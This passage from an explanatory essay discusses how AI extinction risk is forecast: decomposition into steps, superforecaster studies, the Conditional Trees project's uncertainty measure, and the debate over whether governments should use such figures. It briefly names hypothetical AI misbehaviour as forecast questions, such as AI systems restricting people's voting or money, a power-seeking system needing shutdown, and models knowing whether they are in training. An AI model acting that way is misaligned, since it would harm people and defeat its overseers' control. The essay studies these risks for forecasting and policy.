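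His best evidence is that businesses forecast this way all the time. An online shop estimates what share of visitors will look at a product, what share of those will put it in the basket, and what share of those will pay, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the final share directly. He gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. Unlike Carlsmith, though, the shop can count the people who reach each stage, so it can observe each conditional frequency without having to imagine that the earlier stages have happened.

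In experiments that Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong reported in 1994, 280 people worked on ten estimation problems, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them together. Breaking a problem into parts improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often reduced accuracy otherwise. People are also unsure about the risk of AI catastrophe, but the experiments used problems with known answers, so they don't show how well people judge a chain of hypothetical events.

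Two later exercises show that the method changes people's answers, but not whether it improves them. The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's six steps also directly estimated the chance that all six would happen. Their estimate was 1%, five times the product of their figures for the separate steps. This gap looks like the bias that Yudkowsky describes, but some of it may come from multiplying group medians, since the result can differ from the median of the forecasters' individual products.

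The other exercise also produced a higher estimate. A group of superforecasters had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% on average. Some months later, seven of them gave probabilities for sixteen detailed scenarios, and the implied average was 0.94%. Two people accounted for the whole rise, one by moving from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers could not tell whether the scenarios or the intervening news had changed their minds.

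### Conditional trees

That exercise was part of a Forecasting Research Institute project. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for nearer-term events that would change people's estimates of extinction risk. The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most worried about AI, and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each, asking what they might see by 2030, 2050 or 2070 that would greatly raise or lower their concern. The researchers then turned the answers into 75 questions with exact conditions for resolving yes or no.

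To compare questions, they calculated how much of a person's uncertainty each answer could be expected to remove. If *p* is the probability of an event, its uncertainty can be measured as

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

Let *U* be extinction and *c* the nearer event. The share of the uncertainty that learning about *c* removes is

1 − [*P*(*c*) · *H*(*P*(*U* given *c*)) + (1 − *P*(*c*)) · *H*(*P*(*U* given not *c*))] / *H*(*P*(*U*)).

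One superforecaster, for example, put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. The same forecaster saw only a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be stopping large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or reaching their money, but would raise the chance of extinction to 10% if that happened. Learning the answer to this question would remove, on average, 25% of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. That is a very high score, and it arises because half of the estimated risk comes from scenarios in which that event happens.

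Eight superforecasters scored thirteen of the interview questions and ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among those due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a difference unlikely to be chance (*p* = .025). Most of the website questions were about milestones in AI's abilities, while the experts' questions were more often about harm and whether developers could control their systems.

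Even the question about voting and money, which ranked first among the 2030 questions for both the superforecasters and a group of worried experts, removed only 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty and 1.3% of the experts'. The superforecasters' figure depended heavily on the one person mentioned above. Over longer periods, the experts' most informative question was whether a capable AI system that passed alignment tests would exist by 2070, while the superforecasters' was whether AI would kill more than a million people without the world responding effectively.

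The experts began at 16.8% and the superforecasters at 0.25%. After going through the sixteen scenarios, the superforecasters said they would raise their estimate about elevenfold, to roughly 10%, if all four of the events that alarmed them most happened. The experts said they would lower theirs to about 10% if nobody had to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050. If these answers are right, the same evidence would not bring the two groups together for decades. The answers are rough at best, because they come from only 8 superforecasters and 11 experts, and some questions were put to just 4 of the experts. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant.

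### Should governments use the numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policy should not rely on such figures at all. They say a trustworthy probability needs either past cases to count, as an insurer has, or a well-tested theory, as astronomers have for an asteroid's path. AI catastrophe has neither, so they consider the estimates personal judgments that look more solid than they are, and call this "pseudo-quantification." They add that governments have to set priorities and do little planning for possibilities such as an alien invasion. They recommend policies that would do good across a wide range of possible risk levels, including a negligible one.

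Much of this is hard to dispute. Multiplying six guesses doesn't make them measurements, and Carlsmith asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly." But critics of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small enough to ignore, and that a government that does nothing is also relying on an estimate. Stating a figure at least lets others see what the estimate is, whereas two officials who agree that the risk is "significant" may have 1% and 40% in mind.

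The unreliability of these estimates matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk by a tenth and cost 0.05% of what a catastrophe would destroy. The rule is worth having if the risk is above 0.5%, so Bates, Carlsmith and Soares should all support it despite their different estimates. A rule that cut the risk equally but cost 1% would be worth having only if the risk were above 10%. Some of their estimates are above 10% and some are below, so a government that used one of them to adopt or reject the rule would be relying on somebody's intuition. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning applies fully to this second kind of decision.

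### Leaving a trail

More recent models have mostly added detail to the early steps. The AI Futures Project's equations concern how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gives separate risks for slow and rapid progress, which amounts to a probability tree with one fork.

A written model lets other researchers work on one step at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's steps to narrower claims, such as the claim that some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are still in training, and reviews the evidence for several of them. Developers can test a claim like that on present systems, but they could not test a general feeling that things will end badly or be fine.

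An explicit model also lets readers see why someone's estimate changed, provided that person updates the steps. Carlsmith's note of May 2022 raised his total to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the six steps, so readers can't tell which of them he had become more worried about. In August 2024 the Institute posted its question about extinction on Metaculus, along with four of the most informative shorter-term questions and paired questions about how each answer would change the forecast. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is open to anyone and runs until 2100. McCaslin and colleagues suggest going back to their forecasters as the first questions resolve in 2030, to see whether they change their estimates by as much as they had said they would.
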